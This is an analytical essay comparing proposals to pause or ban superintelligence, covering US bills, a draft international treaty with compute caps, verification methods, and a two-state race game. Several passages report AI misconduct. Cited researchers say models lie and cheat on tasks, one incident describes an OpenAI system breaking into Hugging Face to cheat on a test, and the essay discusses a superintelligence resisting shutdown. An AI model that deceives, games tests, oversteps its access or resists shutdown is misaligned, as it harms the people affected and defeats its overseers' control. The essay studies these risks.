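The three bills that Hashim and colleagues consider the most serious contain no general pause or permanent ban. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would prohibit the release of each advanced model until the regulator approved it, which would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

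The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to the calls for a slowdown. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, while allowing development to continue. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If models keep improving at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the models the law eventually governs could be very different from those its drafters had in mind.

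The table classifies the proposals whose terms are clear enough to compare.

| Proposal | What stops | What ends the halt | Who decides | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months passing | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Moratorium |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Nobody named | Conditional prohibition |
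| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Building AI data centres | A new AI law that expressly ends it | Congress | Moratorium in name, with the same exit as a standing ban |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | Repeal | Congress | Standing ban |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Developing other advanced AI | A working regulator with rules and model reviews | New federal department | Moratorium |
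| Aguirre's wording, September 2026 | General systems beyond the current frontier | Proof of sufficient alignment, control and oversight | Independent authority | Conditional prohibition |
| Casar's "skinny bill", November 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | "Better control on the situation" | Nobody named | Moratorium, though he calls it a ban |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Releasing an advanced model | Approval of that model | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Conditional prohibition |
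| NSA request, December 2026 | Cryptography research at two companies, except by a small team | Not made public | Not made public | Requested pause |

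## Which does the case against building superintelligence support?

The main argument against building superintelligence is that people might permanently lose control of it. A system that could outthink everyone might stop people from switching it off, and if its goals were incompatible with human survival, people would have no chance to correct the mistake. Unlike the complaint that nobody has consented to the experiment, this argument depends on facts that could change. If researchers learned how to control such a system, the main reason for not building it would disappear.

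That argument seems to support a pause, though a pause is worthwhile only if somebody learns something during it. The most detailed plans for halting AI allow for decades of waiting.

### What could a pause teach?

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a worldwide halt to frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence" that work can resume without risking catastrophe. They suggest starting with a pause of months or years, during which governments would prepare a longer moratorium. More modestly, they ask for an "off switch" made up of the laws, institutions and technology that would let governments stop AI development everywhere if they chose to. They think even people who doubt the danger should want that option.

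Researchers would have plenty to study during a halt, because nobody fully understands existing AI systems. An AI's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers, rather than from instructions engineers write line by line. Nobody can say with certainty why the finished system makes a particular choice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that current models still lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts, and that users can easily trick them into giving forbidden answers. Researchers could work on all of these problems without training anything more powerful.

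Solving them might not be enough. Scher and colleagues also expect that much harder problems of alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, will appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, experiments on today's models could show that developers are not ready for superintelligence, but not that they are ready. Human cloning raised the same difficulty, because the only direct evidence of its safety would have come from cloned children.

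Some AI companies hope to avoid this problem by having AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough at it, while better ones are more likely to be dangerous. That is a reason not to rely on the plan, though it doesn't show that the plan would fail.

Developers could also move forward in small steps. Researchers would predict how a slightly larger model would behave, and developers would then train it under supervision and check the prediction. A long run of correct predictions would be better evidence than any study of a single model, although it could not rule out a sudden change at the next step. The choice is less stark than it was for cloning because many systems are possible between today's models and superintelligence.

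Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting a halt. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they took on. There would also need to be an established consensus that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls against misuse, and a single project would have to do the work cautiously under global monitoring. The first is the most useful exit condition because outsiders could check it. The second has the same weakness as the 2025 superintelligence statement, since scientists could disagree indefinitely about whether there was a consensus.

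### The draft agreement

The same paper includes a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban members from developing superintelligence and cap the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train an AI.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
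| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

Some companies had already trained models above the upper limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, for example. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty body could exempt larger projects it judged safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

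The treaty would have unlimited duration. Its title refers to "premature" creation and its preamble to "present conditions", but the conditions for lifting the halt appear only in the accompanying discussion, not in the articles. Governments would hold a review conference every three years, with no test for deciding whether to relax the rules. Although Scher and colleagues want a conditional prohibition, the treaty as drafted is a standing ban with regular reviews.

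### Why restrict research as well as computing?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 3⁵ × 10²⁴ operations now, so a fixed limit would allow 243 times as much effective computation.

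The effect on small runs may matter more, because nobody would be monitoring them. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside monitored data centres. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could perform 10²² operations in roughly a week. After a little over four years of threefold annual improvement, an unreported run of that size would achieve as much as the largest run the treaty allowed at the start.

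Governments could lower the limits every year, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A quite different approach to AI might need far less computing power from the start.

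The draft therefore restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many sites, and on making better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general.

The figure of 243 is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. The threefold yearly trend comes from a period when companies could test ideas in very large experiments, and a cap on training would probably slow it even if research stayed legal. At 1.5-fold a year, the gain over five years would be less than eightfold. But AI now does some of the research itself, and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that the older trend could also be too low. Either way, a limit on computing alone would weaken over time, which matters much more for a twenty-year halt than for a six-month one.

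### Five years, two decades or forever

Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. They think it may still be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and people in a hurry are more likely to trust a bad solution. Even if alignment proved easy, governments would also need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. The draft prepares for a long halt that leaders could cut short, because a short one would need extending just when companies were most eager to restart.

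They nevertheless expect development to resume, and want to ensure that superintelligence benefits humanity "when eventually developed". Barnett and Scher likewise hope that a more mature field will one day build it cautiously. So even some of the strongest advocates of a halt aren't arguing for a permanent one.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, comes closer to supporting a standing prohibition. He calls an international prohibition the only solution and names no condition for ending it. He argues that no technical way to control AIs far more capable than people is "in sight", and that even if one scientist found a way, nothing would stop a less careful company from going ahead without it. He says governments can still enforce a ban because advanced AI depends on a few chip suppliers and on data centres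 that use as much power as small cities, but warns that within a few years the hardware needed might be too small to monitor.

These are good reasons to act soon, but they do not show that a ban should be permanent. Researchers might still find a solution, though none is in sight today, and a treaty could require every company to use it. Miotti himself has supported a fixed term. *A Narrow Path* (2024), his earlier plan with colleagues, aimed to prevent superintelligence for two decades, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025).

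A permanent ban needs a stronger premise than a pause does. One is Yampolskiy's view that nobody can ever control a superintelligence, which would make safety research during a pause futile. Another is that people would be worse off even with a superintelligence that did what they asked, perhaps because they would stop making important decisions for themselves. Safety research could not answer this objection, but it depends on a judgement about what makes a good life, and people disagree about that much more than about whether extinction would be bad.

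Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the effects of AI at Stanford, rejects the danger itself. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, his reply to Miotti in Persuasion, he argues that computers have no goals except those people give them. He cites the incident where OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent such behaviour, and once free, the system simply finished its assignment and reported the results. This is a fair account of why the system acted as it did, but it is not very reassuring, because the system attacked another company to cheat on a test. That suggests an AI can do serious damage while pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

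### Lives lost to delay

Any halt would postpone the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. Kaplan's example is self-driving cars, which he thinks could prevent 80 to 90% of the harm from road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year. The draft agreement leaves room for self-driving cars, so the example is a weak objection to it. The more serious worry is about treatments that only a superintelligence could discover.

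In his 2026 work on the timing of superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die without an enormous advance in medicine. Someone who cares only about people who already exist may therefore accept a considerable risk to get that advance sooner.

A simple calculation shows what this implies for the length of a halt. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, and that building it now would carry a 15% risk of killing everyone. For people alive today, a halt of *n* years saves more lives than it costs if:

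(1 − remaining risk) × 0.9925ⁿ > 0.85

A one-year halt is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from 15% to below about 14.4%. A ten-year halt has to bring it below 8.4%. A halt longer than about 22 years would lead to more deaths than it could prevent, even if it removed the risk completely. If the initial risk were 50%, that limit would be about 92 years.

The assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death strongly favors hurrying, so the true limits are probably longer. The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. Extinction would deprive them of any life at all, and if they count equally, even a small reduction in the risk could justify waiting for generations. But a permanent ban would deny them the benefits of superintelligence too. Whether or not they are counted, the harm from delay supports stopping while the risk is falling and resuming when further waiting no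 longer reduces it enough to justify the delay.

### What happens when a halt ends?

A pause that stops only one part of AI development can lead to a sudden jump afterwards. In mid-2025 Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If governments banned large training runs for those two years but allowed chip production and research to continue, the first model after the pause could use ten times as much computation and methods nine times as efficient. Together, these would give it ninety times the effective computation of its predecessor, and nobody would have tested a model of intermediate scale.

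The draft agreement restricts research, so fewer unused ideas would accumulate. The agreement also lets the treaty's governing council limit chip production, mainly so that a country could not stockpile chips and then leave. Governments could reduce the jump further by raising the training limit gradually. The risk of a jump is therefore a good objection to narrow pauses with a fixed end date, such as the one in the 2023 open letter, but a weaker one to a broad halt that ends in stages.

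A broad halt may instead last too long. Under the draft, a limit stays in place unless the United States and China both agree to relax it permanently, much as the whaling moratorium has stayed in place. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the limits immediately, for thirty days. A country may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, so withdrawal would not be a practical way to resume the halted work.

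Scher and colleagues regard this resistance to short-term pressure as an advantage. If resuming too early could kill everyone, it makes sense for relaxing the rules to be harder than tightening them. But governments could still write exit conditions into the treaty and vote at every review conference on whether developers had met them. An unjustified extension would then be more embarrassing, and a reckless restart would be no easier.

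### Naming the forbidden work

Kaplan's best objection is that nobody can ban superintelligence without a test for it. He writes in Persuasion that no clear line separates superintelligence from current systems, or dangerous research from other advanced AI research. He thinks an effective ban would have to stop all related research and withdraw today's leading models.

The draft agreement mostly avoids measuring intelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no one could safely test. But it also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only need to count the operations used in training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but they concede that nobody can reliably predict its capabilities before training it.

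Counting operations works less well for research. A mathematician who finds a faster way to train medical software may unknowingly have found a faster way to train a general-purpose AI. The draft leaves such cases to a research division within the treaty's technical body, which could classify work as permitted, monitored or prohibited and change the categories as the field develops. Kaplan is therefore right that the boundary would be unclear and would catch some harmless work, but he is wrong that existing models would have to be given up, at least if nobody can use them to build something much more dangerous. That condition is less likely to hold the longer governments wait.

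### Would a state stop if its rivals might not?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Supporters of a treaty accept that some countries might go ahead regardless, and *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls for enforcement that would make evasion difficult and costly. Miotti compares the task to nuclear non-proliferation and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons after the treaty against their spread took effect. This makes the comparison less encouraging, because it could be catastrophic for even one country to build superintelligence.

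Critics of a moratorium often say that every state is better off racing, whatever its rivals do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test this claim with a game between two states. Each chooses either to race or to pause and make its system safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control. The payoffs are:

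- **Winning safely:** 1
- **Losing to a rival that keeps control:** 1 − W, where W is the advantage of coming first
- **Loss of control by either state:** −C for both

C is therefore the harm from losing control, measured against the benefit of a safe win. If the rival pauses, pausing is better than racing when:

C > (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))(1 − P) − 1

If the rival races, pausing is better when:

C > ((1 − r)W/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)(1 − P) − 1

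Here r is the 15% risk from racing, and P is a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. The higher σ is, the more the contest depends on luck and the less on capability. The table shows how large C must be when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1).

| State's chance of winning an even contest | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
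|---|---|---|
| 10% | C above 3.7 | C above 16.8 |
| 25% | C above 2.9 | C above 13.8 |
| 50% | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 75% | C above 0.3 | C above 3.9 |
| 90% | Always | C above 1.0 |

For two equal states, racing is the better choice if C is below 1.6, and pausing is better if C is above 8.9. Between those values, each state wants to pause if the other does and to race if the other does. Being able to check what the other state is doing is most valuable in this range, because it could let both states pause, which they prefer to racing.

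The weaker state is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning and C is 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, while the rival races in the hope of overtaking. A government that believes losing control would mean extinction should set C far above any value in the table. Governments continue to race, which suggests that they do not believe the risk is near 15%, or that they do not behave like the rational players in the model.

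The result depends heavily on how the model defines a pause. A state that pauses makes its system perfectly safe, and one of the two states still builds superintelligence. The model therefore describes a moratorium that succeeds and then ends. Pausing would be much less attractive if the safety work failed. A permanent ban is harder to sustain because nobody wins while it holds, so the first state to break it could still win and might have no competition. If that state were certain to win, and each state valued life under the ban at half a safe win, two equal states would keep to the ban only if C were above about 2.3, compared with 1.6 for the moratorium.

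Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the states always wins, so a higher σ only makes the contest more like a coin toss. A higher σ does help the case for pausing, since the thresholds for equal states fall to 0.8 and 2.2 when σ is 0.2. The game also has only two players and one round, and it treats each state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government facing an election may act differently, and that more players would probably make a moratorium harder to achieve.

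They are optimistic that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite opinion polls, statements by scientists and the international summits of 2023 and 2024. Trump's rejection of international limits on AI in September 2026 is more recent evidence against this. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. That is a reason to scrutinize the team's choice of assumptions, though not to doubt the algebra.

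### Checking compliance

To verify a halt, governments would have to know where the chips are, what they are being used for and what researchers are working on. The draft agreement gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s and move it into a monitored facility. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. For the smallest clusters, governments would depend on sales records, police investigations and informers. New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

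Kaplan objects that a large data centre might be mining bitcoin or streaming films, and he is right that satellite images could not show what it is used for. The draft provides for inspectors and cameras inside, measurements of power use and network traffic, and reruns of some of the declared work to check that the owner described it honestly. Training also requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent it. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, nevertheless acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work.

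In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated how ready the technology was for each task. "High" means no technical obstacle remains, and "low" means nobody has a working prototype.

| Task | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments | High |
| Finding chips | Location tracking built into the chip | Low |
| Checking their use | Continuous monitoring of data centres | High |
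| Checking their use | Controls built into the chip | Low |
| Checking personal computers | Monitoring or restricting them | Low |
| Policing research | Tracking key researchers | High |
| Policing research | Defining and banning dangerous topics | Medium |
| Policing research | Monitoring researchers' work and computers | Medium |

Most of the methods that are technically ready are intrusive because they require people to be on site. To use them, governments would still have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

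The draft allows inspections of suspected secret sites at 24 hours' notice only if the governing council agrees unanimously. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and other countries could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on the site. The threat of these responses might deter cheating, but acting on it could start a war over a legitimate data centre.

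Monitoring people raises different objections. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom only a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that a private company in sole control of superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, and that limits on the inspectors' authority would help. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but if it is a century away, thousands of researchers would be under surveillance to prevent something nobody was close to building.

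In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence, so the draft concentrates on stopping new training. If current models already speed up AI research as much as METR estimates, inspectors would have to check what people ask those models to do, as well as watch researchers. Developers could train models to refuse forbidden research, which Barnett and colleagues consider technically ready, but developers no longer control the many models that people have already downloaded.

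A permanent ban would need this apparatus forever, rather than only until an exit condition is met, as with a moratorium. Under a permanent ban, inspectors would also have more to watch each time computer hardware improved.
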